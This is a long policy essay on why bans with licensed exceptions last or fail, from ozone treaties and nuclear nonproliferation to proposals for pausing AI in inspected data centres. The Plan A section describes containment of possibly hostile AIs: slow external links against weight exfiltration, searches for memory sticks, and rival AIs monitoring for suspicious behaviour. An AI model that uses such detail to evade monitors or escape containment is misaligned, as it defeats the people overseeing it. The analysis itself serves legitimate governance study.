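Methyl bromide is the best comparison because the same treaty exempts two uses of the gas. Critical uses fell by more than 99.9 per cent in twenty years under yearly limits that other countries had to approve. Quarantine use, which had no limit or review, fell by perhaps a fifth. The uses differ, since quarantine officials cannot risk letting in a new pest, but the American nurseries suggest that the rules mattered as well as the need for the gas.

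Permits for scientific whaling had a catch limit and an expiry date, and Japan openly reported its catches. None of this reduced the catch much, because the government that wanted the whales also decided how many science required and could renew its own permits as often as it liked. Limits work better when the applicant cannot change them, as with the one-tonne ceiling on chemical agents. That ceiling was never meant to fall, because armies will need to test protective equipment for as long as anyone might use nerve gas.

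The exemptions that disappeared could not have ended without substitutes, since no health ministry would have left asthma patients without inhalers. But a substitute doesn't end an exemption if users can ignore it. Under the yearly reviews, an exemption could be renewed only if there was no substitute, so each new one weakened the next application. The reviews also gave drug companies a reason to develop substitutes, because the permission to use CFCs would not last.

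Whether an exemption lasts also depends on what happens when members disagree. A critical-use exemption ended unless members renewed it, so a deadlock would have ended it. The quarantine exemption continues unless members agree to limit it, and the same has been true of the smallpox stocks since 2002.

Strict reviewers may drive an applicant out of the treaty, as Japan's departure shows. The members of the Montreal Protocol reduced this risk by granting large exemptions at first and cutting them later. Leaving was also expensive, because the protocol bars members from trading the controlled chemicals with countries outside it.

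## What explains why some of these arrangements last and others fail?

Japan left the whaling convention after the other members refused to let it resume commercial whaling. Any outsider under a ban must similarly weigh the benefits of the forbidden technology against the drawbacks of getting it. Some theories of why bans last focus on those drawbacks, and others on inspections, punishment or quarrels among the licensed holders.

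### When abstaining pays

An outsider is better off abstaining as long as

S + C(t) + pL ≥ B

B is the benefit of the technology, and C(t) is the cost of acquiring it, which usually falls over time (t). An outsider who tries to acquire it has a chance p of being caught and losing L, so the expected loss is p times L. S is the reward for abstaining, such as trade or military protection.

Suppose a technology is worth 100 to a government. Acquiring it now would cost 80, and the cost halves every ten years. The reward for abstaining is 20, and the expected loss from acquiring the technology is 30. The cost, reward and expected loss add up to 130, more than the technology is worth, so the government abstains. The reward and expected loss always total 50, so it keeps abstaining until the cost falls below 50, which takes 10 × log₂(80/50) years, or about 6.8.

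A reward of 30 would extend the ban to 10 years, and a reward of 40 to about 14. Doubling the chance of detection instead would raise the expected loss to 60 and make the ban last 20 years. If the government also received a reward of 40, the loss and the reward would total 100, and it would abstain even if the technology cost nothing.

Real costs may drop suddenly. If a spy brought home designs that halved the cost in the third year, from about 65 to 32, the ban would fail at once. Khan's theft of centrifuge designs probably had a similar effect in Pakistan.

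Verdier (2008), in *Multilateralism, Bilateralism, and Exclusion in the Nuclear Proliferation Regime*, uses a similar condition to explain who joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty, and adds a second for secret cheating. A secret cheat keeps the reward until someone catches it, so a government abstains only if C(t) + p(S + L) is at least B. If the chance of detection, p, is 0.3 and L is 100, the ban in the example lasts only 3.2 years against secret cheating. Doubling the reward adds less than a year and a half, while doubling the chance of detection adds almost twelve years. Rewards therefore do little to restrain a government that expects to hide its programme, as Iraq did while it was a treaty member.

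In Verdier's account, states with little use for the bomb joined the treaty on its ordinary terms. Others needed a separate threat or promise, and a few wanted the bomb so much that the superpowers gave up trying to include them. He also finds that when penalties for staying out are harsher, penalties for cheating must be harsher too, because the pressure to join brings in reluctant members who are more tempted to cheat.

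The benefit of a weapon also depends on what rivals do. In 1963 Sweden's prime minister told the United States that his country could build nuclear weapons fairly quickly but did not want to, and that its decision would depend on whether West Germany acquired them. When one country acquires a weapon, it can therefore raise the benefit of having one for several other governments at once.

Nobody can measure these quantities well enough to predict when a real ban will fail, and anyone can easily explain an outcome afterwards by assuming that B was high or low. The condition is more useful for comparing ways to prolong a ban, and for showing that a ban can fail even if nobody relaxes the rules.

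### Inspections that could help an attacker

Better detection prolongs a ban, but governments that want a ban often refuse inspectors. Coe and Vaynman (2019) argue in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* that inspections thorough enough to catch cheating may also reveal how to attack the inspected country.

In their model, one state might arm and another monitors it. The monitoring must be close enough to deter cheating without revealing so much that the monitoring state would rather attack, or build up its own forces, than keep the agreement. If no level of inspection meets both requirements, the two states can't make a deal that depends on inspectors. But if inspections revealed nothing else of military value, some deal would always be possible, however tempting the forbidden weapon was.

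The first test case is Iraq after the Gulf War. It had suspended its weapons programmes by 1996, though it planned to resume them once sanctions ended. To confirm the suspension, inspectors needed access to Saddam Hussein's palaces and to the security office that had hidden the programmes. The same office guarded Saddam, the United States was trying to overthrow him, and the CIA had infiltrated earlier inspection teams. He obstructed the inspectors, and American officials took this as evidence that he still had something to hide.

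Between the world wars, the great powers limited battleships but not armies or air forces. Battleships took years to build, usually in the open, so spies could count them. Limits on aircraft and soldiers would have required inspectors, and Britain feared they would discover what its navy minister called the "bareness of the cupboard".

In the 1980s the United States proposed inspecting Soviet missile sites at any time, then realised that it could not accept such inspections itself. The two sides agreed on narrower inspections. At one factory, a sensor could show whether a departing missile was of the banned type without revealing the design of the permitted ones.

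The arms races in these three settings account for almost 40 per cent of the world's military spending over two centuries. The rivals had other reasons to arm, so the inspection problem didn't cause all of that spending. The Iraqi case also depends on rejecting the common view that Saddam wanted Iran to believe he had the weapons. But the argument fits Iran's objections to inspections in 2026 well.

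The problem was smaller where checks revealed few other secrets. Researchers could trace illegal CFC-11 to eastern China from stations in South Korea and Japan, without entering a Chinese factory. WHO inspects two laboratories, and neither government's defences depend on keeping their contents secret. The problem hardly arises within a single country, because a ruler can order an inspection. The shogunate read the Sakai gunsmiths' accounts without having to reassure them that it would not attack.

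Coe and Vaynman think trusted third parties, better satellites and more open societies would make agreements easier. Political change at home may help too, according to *Enemies in Agreement*, New Books Network's summary of Vaynman's 2026 book. South Africa dismantled its nuclear bombs during such a change.

### Treaties that enforce themselves

No world government can punish a state that breaks a treaty, so other states must have their own reasons to punish it. Barrett (2008), in *Climate treaties and the imperative of enforcement*, argues that a successful environmental treaty must attract members, make them comply and require a real change in behaviour. It is easy for a treaty to do only one or two of these. Nearly every country joined the UN's framework convention on climate change and complied perfectly, but it did not require them to cut emissions.

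The Kyoto Protocol, a later climate treaty, required some countries to make cuts, but its penalties were weak. A country that exceeded its limit by 100 tonnes was supposed to cut an extra 130 tonnes in the next period. But it could demand a looser limit for that period before agreeing to take part, so the penalty might have no effect.

The Montreal Protocol's members threatened to ban trade in ozone-destroying chemicals with countries that stayed out. The threat was believable because a trade ban would also help the members, by stopping production from moving to non-members. Barrett writes that the members never had to carry out the threat. Rich countries also paid poorer ones for the cost of complying, contributing $2.27 billion by July 2007. The members thus raised both the reward and the expected loss in the abstention condition.

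Favourable circumstances helped the Montreal Protocol. Barrett acknowledges that ozone loss harmed every country, that substitutes were fairly cheap and that the companies making the old chemicals were best placed to sell the new ones. Some economists have argued that such treaties merely formalise what governments would have done anyway. Swanson and Mason (2002), in *The Impact of International Environmental Agreements*, compared the emissions expected with and without cooperation and concluded that the Protocol had a real effect.

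The Non-Proliferation Treaty has weaker enforcement because punishing an offender often hurts the country that does the punishing, as the United States found with Pakistan and China feared with North Korea. A government that expects other countries to hesitate can discount even a severe official penalty, so L in the abstention condition should be the loss that government expects rather than the official penalty.

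### Cheating and competition in cartels

The licensed holders resemble a cartel, in which companies agree to keep prices high. Each member gains from the arrangement but could gain more by cheating while the others comply.

Suppose n equal companies share a monopoly profit every year. A company that cheats by undercutting the others can take nearly the whole profit for one year, after which cooperation ends and nobody makes a profit. If each company values next year's profit at a fraction d of this year's, cooperation is worth at least as much as cheating only if d is at least 1 − 1/n. Larger groups therefore need more patient members: d must be at least 0.5 for two companies and at least 0.9 for ten.

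*What Determines Cartel Success?* (Levenstein and Suslow, 2006) reviews studies of real cartels. The average cartel lasted about five years, but many collapsed within a year and some survived for decades. A diamond cartel run by De Beers lasted a century before its first breakdown. Cheating destroyed some cartels, but new competitors and disputes over terms were more common causes of failure. Members often get better at settling disputes with experience, but new competitors become more likely over time because high prices attract them.

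Venice's mirror-makers lost their lead to a new competitor, the French royal company, rather than to cheating among themselves. For the English stationers, disputes were the greater danger. They bought off John Wolfe with a share of a royal patent, but had nothing comparable to offer the scholars who later helped end their monopoly.

Nuclear suppliers also compete for customers. Gheorghe (2019), in *Proliferation and the Logic of the Nuclear Market*, argues that fewer countries can get what they need for a bomb when suppliers act as a cartel, and that rivalry among the great powers makes it harder for suppliers to do so. In the 1970s, for example, France was willing to sell South Korea a reprocessing plant, while the United States wanted to block the sale.

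The five-year average life of cartels is a poor forecast of how long a ban with licensed holders will last. Levenstein and Suslow exclude state-run cartels such as OPEC, the group of oil exporters, because governments have aims besides profit and different means of enforcement. A company in an illegal cartel can't ask the police to shut down a newcomer, but the English printers' guild could have an illegal press broken up.

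### Which weapons bans succeed

*Artificial Intelligence and Arms Control* (Scharre and Lamberth, 2022) examines attempts to restrict weapons from ancient times to the present. They conclude that governments weigh a weapon's military value against how horrible they consider it, and that military value matters most. Even when governments want a ban, it will last only if the rules are clear, armies can realistically follow them, each side can see what the others are doing, and not too many countries have to agree.

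Complete bans have usually done better than rules about how to use a weapon. Governments have largely respected the ban on lasers designed to blind people permanently, but their attempts to limit submarine attacks and the bombing of cities collapsed in wartime. Narrow wording can also leave gaps. In 1899 governments banned shells filled with poison gas but not the release of gas from canisters, a method Germany used in the First World War.

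Scharre and Lamberth also count the bans on landmines and cluster bombs as largely successful. That is generous, because the United States, Russia and China never joined either treaty, and five of Russia's neighbours have left the landmine treaty since Russia invaded Ukraine in 2022.

Their finding about complete bans suggests that any ban with licensed holders should do badly, since it is incomplete. The historical cases suggest that how well such a ban does depends on how the rules define the exception. A list of permitted places or people is about as clear as a complete ban. Anyone can tell whether a laboratory is one of the two that may keep smallpox, or whether a printer is one of the twenty on the list. Exceptions for a purpose are much harder to judge, as the Soviet vaccine institutes and Japan's scientific whaling showed. The Tokugawa limits on using farm guns were easier to enforce,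 because a shot fired at a neighbour was hard to hide.

Scharre and Lamberth argue that fear of retaliation keeps many of these bans going. Armies that could have used poison gas often held back because the enemy had it too. Under a licensed ban, a country without a license has given up the weapon, so it can't threaten the license holders with retaliation in kind. Unlicensed countries such as Brazil and Argentina can still restrain each other, but neither can make the United States disarm.

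### Will someone eventually build everything?

Some writers doubt that any of this matters in the long run. If Bostrom's completion conjecture is right, a ban can only delay an important technology. Barnett, Besiroglu and Erdil (2025), of Mechanize, a company that wants to automate the whole economy, make a stronger claim in *The future of AI is already written*. They argue that AI systems able to replace workers entirely are inevitable because they will be far more useful than tools that only assist people. In their view, a developer can only hasten such systems or wait for someone else to build them.

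In *Technocalvinism*, Drago replies that people have steered technology before and can do so again. Supporters of this view often point to path dependence, the way early choices affect what people build later. MIT Technology Review's *Prophets of Inevitability* cites the household refrigerator, which runs on an electric motor instead of burning gas because the electricity industry influenced consumers decades ago. But households would have had refrigerators either way, so the example shows only that people can choose between two ways of getting the same capability.

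A stronger reason to care about delay is that it can change the order in which inventions arrive. Sandberg sees no strong reason why vaccines had to come after long sea voyages. If they had come first, they could have prevented the epidemics that followed Europeans to the Americas. He recommends speeding up technologies that reduce a danger so that they arrive before the technologies that create it.

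The historical cases are compatible with the completion conjecture. Where outsiders badly wanted a technology, someone usually acquired it or found a substitute. But the conjecture has no deadline, so no ban of finite length could refute it. Delay can still be useful. Constantinople survived two Arab sieges while it alone had Greek fire. By 2018, when the horsepox experiment suggested that outsiders might be able to make smallpox, American regulators had approved the first drug against it.

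### The cases compared

The table compares eleven arrangements. It leaves out Ottoman printing, since the sultans probably never banned it.

| Case | Duration | Chokepoint | Outside rivalry | Verification | Reward for outsiders | Cause of erosion |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tokugawa firearms | About 245 years | Gunsmiths, loosely controlled | Little until 1853 | Village registers; reports of orders | Guns for farm work; peace | Disorder at home, then foreign threat |
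| Greek fire | Up to 500 years; perhaps 200 against the Arabs | Ingredients and divided knowledge | Strong | Guarded production | None | Possible copying; loss of recipe or ingredients |
| Venetian mirrors | About 160 years | Skilled glassmakers | Strong | Supervision on one island | None | Recruitment; better French method |
| British textile machines | 148 years in law; 19 for Arkwright's machines in America | Skilled mechanics | Strong | Customs checks and oaths | Cheap British cloth | Emigration; machine makers' need for customers |
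| English printing | 109 years, with gaps | Presses and type | Dutch printers | Guild searches | Almost none | Opposition to the guild's monopoly |
| American encryption exports | About 50 years | None for software | Foreign companies by the 1990s | Export licences | Easy approval for weak encryption | Copying; commercial demand |
| American atomic monopoly | 4 years | Uranium and plutonium | Very strong | None agreed | Baruch Plan, never adopted | Soviet programme, helped by spies |
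| Non-Proliferation Treaty | 56 years so far | Uranium and plutonium | Strong in some regions | Inspections | Nuclear power; neighbours' restraint | Leaked designs; less superpower cooperation |
| Biological Weapons Convention | 51 years so far; Soviet Union cheated from the start | None | Strong in the Cold War | None | Rivals' promises | Peaceful research as cover |
| Smallpox virus | 43 years so far | Virus samples | Weak | Inspections at two sites | Little, but little to give up | Synthesis from published DNA |
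| Montreal Protocol | 39 years so far | Chemical factories | Commercial | Reports and air samples | Money and trade | Illegal CFC-11, since reduced |

The durations measure different things. Some count the years a law was in force, and others count the years before outsiders caught up.

Sandberg finds that bans tend to work when the technology needs large, expensive and visible equipment, when few people want it, or when a single authority makes and enforces the decisions. Nuclear weapons meet the first condition, smallpox meets the second, and Tokugawa Japan comes closest to the third. Encryption met none of them by the 1990s, and the export controls on it ended within a decade.

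Several older arrangements lasted more than a century even though outsiders received almost nothing in return. This may be because technology changed slowly. If the cost in the earlier example halved every hundred years instead of every ten, the same ban would last 68 years. Copying Venice's methods in a fast-moving field today would therefore probably produce a much shorter delay.

Eleven cases are too few to separate all these causes. Five factors that were each either present or absent could combine in 32 ways, so most combinations don't appear in any of the cases. Some factors also tend to occur together. Inspectors can keep track of uranium largely because it passes through a few big plants, so the effect of verification is hard to distinguish from that of the chokepoint. Weak demand is just as hard to distinguish from good rules, because most laboratories gave up smallpox willingly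 and Japanese lords at peace needed few new guns.

The period in which an arrangement was made also matters. Only the twentieth-century treaties offered foreign governments substantial rewards, but international inspectors appeared in the same period, and technology was changing faster by then. Historians therefore can't tell how long the Venetian monopoly would have lasted if Venice had paid France not to make mirrors.

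The American atomic monopoly and the Non-Proliferation Treaty concerned the same weapon and the same scarce materials, but the monopoly ended after four years, while most countries still obey the treaty. The treaty's rewards and inspections probably explain part of the difference. But the main outsider in 1945 was the Soviet Union, which had far more resources and a stronger motive to build a bomb than most of the countries that later joined the treaty.

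The Montreal Protocol's two exemptions for methyl bromide are a better comparison, and they suggest that the rules made a difference. Venice, however, applied much the same restrictions to makers of mirrors and fine tableware but kept its lead in mirrors about sixty years longer, so the restrictions alone can't explain how long either lead lasted.

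## How would proposals to pause AI use licensed data centres?

The main plans for pausing AI would let people keep using existing models. Governments would confine large groups of chips to data centres open to inspectors, and limit what the operators could train there. The aim is to stop anyone from building superintelligence, an AI much more capable than people at every mental task, until researchers know how to make it safe. The plans differ on whether anyone should build more powerful models in the meantime.

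In 2023 Jason Hausenloy, Andrea Miotti and Claire Dennis proposed a laboratory called the Multinational AGI Consortium, which would be the only institution in the world allowed to develop advanced general-purpose AI. (AGI, artificial general intelligence, usually means a system that matches people across all mental tasks.) Member states would ban such work everywhere else and share the benefits of the consortium's work, while companies could still build AI for narrow purposes. The idea resembles the Baruch Plan for nuclear work. The three left open whether governments would ever agree to it.

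Scher and colleagues mention joint projects of this kind among the alternatives to their own plan. They reject the alternatives because nobody knows how to align an advanced AI (make it reliably pursue the goals people intend), and an international body wouldn't know either.

### A fixed limit on training

The draft agreement by Scher and colleagues licenses nobody to build superintelligence. It limits the number of computing operations (FLOP) used in a training run. Runs above 10²⁴ FLOP would be illegal, runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ would need permission, and smaller ones would be unrestricted. The upper limit is deliberately low. The Chinese company DeepSeek used about three times that much computation to train its V3 model, which was near the most advanced models in August 2025. A stricter limit of 10²³ FLOP would apply to further training of models that existed before the agreement.

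Anyone with more computing power than 16 of Nvidia's H100 chips, which together cost about $500,000 in 2025, would have to keep it at a declared site. The limit follows from the thresholds. Running at half their top speed, 16 H100s perform about 1.6 × 10¹⁶ operations a second, so they need about a week to reach 10²² FLOP and two years to reach 10²⁴. Someone with fewer chips could do small training runs unwatched, but a forbidden run would take too long to be practical.

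States would have 120 days to find, register and consolidate the larger clusters. A big data centre could stay where it was and remain privately owned. The owner of a small cluster might have to move the chips to a larger site and use them remotely, as cloud customers already do.

Before a training run that needed permission, the developer would have to show the training code and data to an international technical body. American and Chinese inspectors at the site would both have to approve the run in writing, and the developer could use only techniques on an approved list. Inspectors would also check that other chips were only running finished models. With the methods of 2025, training needs much faster connections between chips than running a model does, so inspectors could require slow cables between these chips. They could also measure power use, install cameras and rerun some of the declared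 jobs. If they still couldn't tell what the chips were doing, the operator would have to switch them off.

Controls on chips would fail if researchers kept learning to do more with fewer of them. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the computation needed for a given level of capability falls by two-thirds each year. They would ban research into better general training methods, more efficient AI chips and ways of spreading a training run across many small sites. Officials would interview researchers and monitor where they worked. Such checks might be feasible for the leading AI companies, which employ roughly 5,000 researchers. But Scher and colleagues admit that a new approach to AI might need only a few people and ordinary computers, so the research ban is probably the hardest part of their agreement to verify.

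An Executive Council would govern the agreement. At first its only members would be the United States and China, and it could act only by consensus. The head of the technical body could tighten a limit alone, but only for 30 days. A deadlock would therefore leave the thresholds unchanged. The consensus rule makes the thresholds hard to relax, but if algorithms improved despite the research ban, the same thresholds would permit more capable models.

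The need for consensus is a greater weakness for surprise inspections. Any member could ask for one, but the Council would have to agree, so the United States or China could block an inspection of its own territory. Each country's intelligence agencies would still be watching the other, and a refusal would look suspicious, but it would not prove a violation. Saddam Hussein's obstruction of inspectors also looked suspicious, even though he had suspended his weapons programmes.

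The technical body could exempt safe uses such as medical technology and self-driving cars, even for runs above the upper threshold. Unlike Japan under the whaling convention, applicants would not decide for themselves whether they needed an exemption. However, the draft sets no expiry date for these exemptions. Under earlier treaties, the exemptions that shrank most were those that users had to keep renewing.

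The agreement proposed by Scher and colleagues would have no end date. They suggest lifting the restrictions after years of successful alignment research, once experts agree that the methods work. A state could leave on 12 months' notice, but it would first have to hand over or disable its large clusters and its equipment for making advanced chips. The Non-Proliferation Treaty requires only three months' notice and doesn't make a departing state surrender its equipment.

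As a last resort, other members could sabotage or bomb a data centre to prevent superintelligence. A small country would have to take that threat seriously, but it is much less believable against the United States or China, which could retaliate with nuclear weapons.

### A limit that rises

*AI 2040*, published by the AI Futures Project in July 2026, would let licensed companies build much more powerful AI. The project, a group of forecasters led by Daniel Kokotajlo, calls its proposal Plan A. It presents the plan as a story about the years to 2040, but intends it as a recommendation, not a prediction.

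In the story, the United States and China make a deal in 2029. According to Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* (2026), whose author contributed to the plan, the two governments first take joint control of the supply of new chips. They then use sales records to find existing chips, most of which are in enormous data centres that are hard to hide. They move the chips to "whitesites", data centres where each country's auditors can inspect the other's work. The forecasters estimate that this would account for 98.5 per cent of existing chips, and they assume each side may hide the rest. The monitoring equipment would take another year or two to develop.

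From the early 2030s, existing companies such as Anthropic and Alibaba train new models at these sites, up to a capability limit that both countries raise together. People everywhere can use the models. Other countries get data centres and a share of the wealth but little say in the decisions. In the mid-2030s the two governments pause development once AIs are about as capable as the greatest human experts. They use these AIs to work on alignment, and development resumes around 2040.

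During the pause, Plan A relies on keeping the AIs contained whether or not they are aligned. The data centres' outside connections are so slow that copying a model out would take decades, and guards search visitors for memory sticks. AIs from other companies and countries watch for suspicious behaviour, and human monitors investigate what they report. Astral Codex Ten accepts that these measures would not contain a superintelligence.

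The planners are in a hurry because they doubt the deal would last. They cite the expiry of New START and the United States' withdrawal from the Iran nuclear agreement after about two years. They also worry about chips hidden from the auditors.

Plan A takes almost the opposite approach to research from Scher and colleagues. It would slow work on better algorithms but require researchers to make their ideas public. Readers of the AI Futures Project's announcement objected that someone might publish a method efficient enough to produce a dangerous AI on modest hardware. One reply was that silencing researchers would make it harder for the public to judge whether the AIs were safe. Another was that secrecy would do little to restrain the American and Chinese governments, which would both know the method and could use it secretly.

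The first objection is strong, because a published method would spread as easily as the smallpox genome did. But the replies are right that secrecy has a real drawback. The forecasters are open to tighter rules if these are politically feasible. They also include an alternative, Plan S, which aims for a much longer halt, and they think it might be better than Plan A.

### Licences in the American bills

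Congress is considering licences too, though mostly for individual AI models. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares three proposals that were before Congress on 4 December 2026. Each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, let the government block dangerous models, and leave stronger state laws in place.

Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require developers to get approval before releasing an advanced model. Hashim and colleagues think this would in effect write the Trump administration's current practice into law. Independent organisations would verify the models. Schiff had already argued in September for outside monitors in AI companies, in *With AI Rapidly Evolving, Congress Cannot Afford to Sit on its Hands* (2026). Approval under the Act would be more like a driving licence than permission to keep smallpox, because any developer whose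 model passed could get it.

The SAFE AI Act comes closer to a pause. It would put government evaluators inside AI companies to test models against federal safety standards before anyone used them, even internally. The regulator could also limit how fast capabilities grew or the inputs to model development, which might include computing power. It could require enough human oversight to rule out fully automated AI research. The Commerce Secretary could order emergency halts almost at once, but most of the other measures would not start for 18 months.

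Representatives Don Beyer, Sara Jacobs and Celeste Maloy announced their plans for the SAFE AI Act on 19 November (Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs, *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation*, 2026). Maloy is its only Republican backer, and the text is still a discussion draft.

The third proposal, Representative Lori Trahan's revised FRONTIER Act, sets no binding federal safety standards. Three Republicans and three Democrats backed the original version in July (Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte, *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI*, 2026). Obernolte, its leading Republican, has not formally joined the revised version.

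Senator Bernie Sanders wants to go further, with a bill that would permanently ban superintelligence and create a Department of Artificial Intelligence to police the industry, as Maura Barrett reported in *Sanders unveils bill to ban AI 'superintelligence'* (2026). A week before he unveiled it, senators said none of the AI bills was advancing, according to Stanciuc (2026) in *Sen.John Kennedy will introduce an AI kill switch bill on Wednesday*.

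None of these proposals had become law by 4 December. A new Congress meets in January 2027, and sponsors will have to reintroduce any bill the current one hasn't passed. Meanwhile, a White House body, the SI Force, has told leading developers to hire outside safety auditors by 31 December.

The table compares the two international plans with the two stricter Commerce Department bills.

| Proposal | What is banned | Who may get permission | What permission allows | Who checks | When the restriction ends |
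|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scher and colleagues' draft | Training above 10²⁴ FLOP; some research | Operators of monitored data centres | Running existing models; training below the limit with approval | American and Chinese inspectors; a technical body | When the Executive Council agrees |
| Plan A | AI above a shared ceiling | Companies at audited sites | Training up to the ceiling | Each country's auditors | Around 2040, if alignment succeeds |
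| MONITOR Act | Releasing advanced models without approval | Any developer | Releasing the approved model | Independent organisations | When the model gets approval |
| SAFE AI Act (draft) | Using models that fail federal standards | Any developer | Using the model internally or releasing it | Government evaluators | When the model meets the standards |

An American law would not bind China, and none of the three Commerce Department bills depends on an agreement with it. But enforcing such a law could train inspectors an international agreement would need. Scher and colleagues expect something similar. They describe stages in which the two governments first share information and give notice of large training runs, before accepting any limits.

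### Should licence holders build more powerful AI?

Scher and colleagues acknowledge that their proposed agreement would give up useful new AI, impose costs on industry and surrender the American lead. They think even a 10 per cent chance of human extinction justifies this. Someone who thinks the chance is far lower could reasonably reject the agreement, because during a halt of perhaps decades people would go without the medicines and other inventions that more capable AI might have produced.

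Plan A would give up much less, and to most people it would hardly feel like a pause. In Astral Codex Ten's account, there would be cures for cancer by 2035 and the economy would more than double in some years. According to *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending*, an introduction to an interview with Kokotajlo, only 8 per cent of Americans would be in paid work by the mid-2030s.

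Scher and colleagues want to prevent the AIs that the licensed companies would have to build to get these benefits. They doubt that anyone can rely on such AIs to solve alignment, because early ones may not be clever enough and more capable ones may not be safe to use. Plan A's supporters answer that guards and monitors could contain an AI at the level of a top human expert even if it were hostile, and that billions of copies could then do useful research.

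Nobody has contained billions of AIs that capable for years, so the supporters' answer is largely untested. Under Plan A, any containment failure would happen at a licensed site while both governments were obeying the rules. The plan by Scher and colleagues avoids that danger, but it depends on governments going without the benefits for much longer.

### Who decides that an AI is safe enough?

Plan A requires the two governments to agree on when to raise the ceiling, when to stop and when to start again. Astral Codex Ten describes them raising it together but gives no procedure for settling a disagreement. If American experts thought a new model was safe and Chinese experts didn't, the plan would depend on one side giving way.

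A ceiling on capability is more likely to cause such disagreements than a limit on computation. Inspectors can estimate the FLOP in a training run before it begins. Scher and colleagues would prefer to limit capabilities directly, but they chose FLOP because nobody can confidently predict before training what an AI will be able to do. Governments following Plan A would instead have to test a model and interpret the results.

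An official who wanted to continue could dismiss a bad result by calling the test unrealistic or by accepting engineers' promises that they had fixed the fault. Soviet officials explained away the Sverdlovsk anthrax outbreak in much the same way, by blaming infected meat. The draft by Scher and colleagues has a similar gap. It lets its technical body halt a training run that shows "worrisome" capabilities or behaviour, but it doesn't define "worrisome".

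Under the agreement that Scher and colleagues propose, a run above the lower threshold needs approval from both countries' inspectors, so a deadlock would prevent it. Plan A's timetable could instead create pressure to end the pause, because companies and governments would expect to resume around 2040. Astral Codex Ten would accept waiting until 2100 for superintelligence once governments had given fully aligned AIs the final say over nuclear weapons. It considers a long delay before that handover dangerous because the deal might fall apart.

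### Would governments agree to this?

In *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility*, Friedman objects that Plan A is written as if a US president could simply carry it out. Private companies own the laboratories and data centres, Congress controls government spending, and the owners can bring challenges in court. Friedman adds that AI could give China's ruling party even more power at home, a danger he thinks the planners ignore.

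Astral Codex Ten concedes that the story assumes a wise and determined America. The story doesn't assume the same of China, which signs because it is behind and would gain from an enforced tie. That is a plausible reason for China to agree in 2029 if it is still behind. It doesn't explain why an American president would give up a lead, or how he would get the plan through Congress.

One reader of the AI Futures Project's announcement thought the government would nationalise the AI companies before making any such deal, because voters dislike the companies and a takeover is a simpler promise. Nationalisation would remove one of Friedman's obstacles, since the state would own the data centres, but it would leave even fewer people in control of them.

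Scher and colleagues write that neither the American nor the Chinese government was worried enough in 2025 to agree to a halt. They expect this to change if leaders understand the danger. The proposals now before Congress suggest that American concern has grown, but they deal mainly with domestic companies.

Some critics say that tracking chips would require a worldwide surveillance state. The Astral Codex Ten post *AI Chip Regulation Is Not A Dystopian Surveillance State* replies that people in the technology industry mistake ordinary regulation for dictatorship. The reply is fair for large data centres. Scher and colleagues point out that two government inspectors are based at every commercial nuclear power station in the United States, and that American slaughterhouses can't operate without inspectors present. But their plan to question researchers and track their jobs goes well beyond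 that kind of inspection.

Both governments would also worry about what foreign inspectors might learn. Data centres hold commercial and military secrets, and Coe and Vaynman found that states often reject inspections that would expose them. To reduce this problem, the Oxford report *Verification for International AI Governance* (2025) suggests that governments install monitoring hardware in data centres and send its records to a separate data centre that both sides have verified. That centre could check the records without revealing their private contents. According to the report, such a scheme could be ready within a few years if governments made a serious effort.

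Verification would not stop a government from openly breaking the deal. Zvi notes in *Introduction for and Reactions to Plan A* that the plan also relies on "mutually assured compute destruction", in which each side could destroy the other's computing power. This resembles nuclear deterrence and would give both countries a reason to hide spare chips where the other couldn't hit them.

### Are AI chips like enriched uranium?

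Scher and colleagues modelled parts of their agreement on the Non-Proliferation Treaty, which offers its members help with nuclear power. Members of their agreement would accept inspections and could keep using AI chips in return, while countries that stayed out could not buy them.

The strongest similarity to nuclear technology is that production has a chokepoint. Nvidia designs most AI chips, the Taiwanese company TSMC makes about 90 per cent of the most advanced processors, and only the Dutch company ASML makes the lithography machines needed to produce them. China is developing its own suppliers, but a new chip industry would be at least as hard to hide as an enrichment plant. Large data centres are also hard to hide. Intelligence agencies could probably find one with 10,000 H100 chips, though Scher and colleagues think the search would become quite difficult for those with fewer than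 100.

Chips are easier to account for than nuclear material. At a plant that handles tonnes of plutonium, a small measurement error can hide the loss of enough for several bombs, whereas an inspector can count chips one by one and record their serial numbers. It is harder to check what the chips are used for. Inspectors can measure how far an operator has enriched a sample of uranium, but a chip that has just been used to train a forbidden model looks the same as one used to answer customers' questions.

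Civilian use also creates a bigger problem with chips than with nuclear fuel. Fuel for a power station must be enriched further before anyone can use it in a bomb, which gives inspectors time to notice. A data centre that serves millions of customers may need only new software and faster cables to begin training. Its civilian uses are also so valuable that governments could hardly close such data centres while they worked out how to inspect them.

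The analogy is weakest once training has finished. Someone who steals enough plutonium for one bomb can make only one, but someone who steals a trained model can copy it as often as they like, and destroying the data centre where it was trained won't delete the copies. By mid-2025, between 50 and 100 models had already been trained with more than 10²⁴ FLOP. Many were open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. Scher and colleagues accept that governments can't stop people from using these, and would try only to prevent large amounts of further training.

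The two arrangements also have different standards of success. Four countries outside the original five now have nuclear weapons, yet most people still credit the Non-Proliferation Treaty with limiting their spread. Scher and colleagues think a single superintelligence, built anywhere, would be about as dangerous as a mass nuclear exchange, so by their standard an AI agreement with the nuclear treaty's record would have failed.

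Scher and colleagues planned to leave existing models in use on the assumption, made in August 2025, that running them would not do much to help anyone create a superintelligence. That assumption is much weaker now, because Astral Codex Ten says coding agents, AIs that write and test software largely by themselves, quickly took over in early 2026. An agreement signed today would probably have to control what operators run as well as what they train, and Scher and colleagues consider limits on running models much harder to verify.

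## How long could a pause built on licensed data centres last?

Estimates run from about a year and a half to more than ten years. *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) models a pause between two rival powers, and in its main example they have reason to keep to it for only 18.9 months. Plan A estimates that a country that hid as many chips as it could would need more than a decade to turn them into a decisive advantage. Nobody has tried such a pause, so both figures depend heavily on assumptions about how fast computing power and algorithms improve.

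### What would wear a pause down

Barnett examines what could leave governments unable to halt AI even if they wanted to. He assumes an agreement like the one Scher and colleagues drafted, with monitored data centres and a limit on FLOP. He rates how hard it would be to undo each of fifteen developments that would weaken the agreement. Six of them concern chips, research and trained models.

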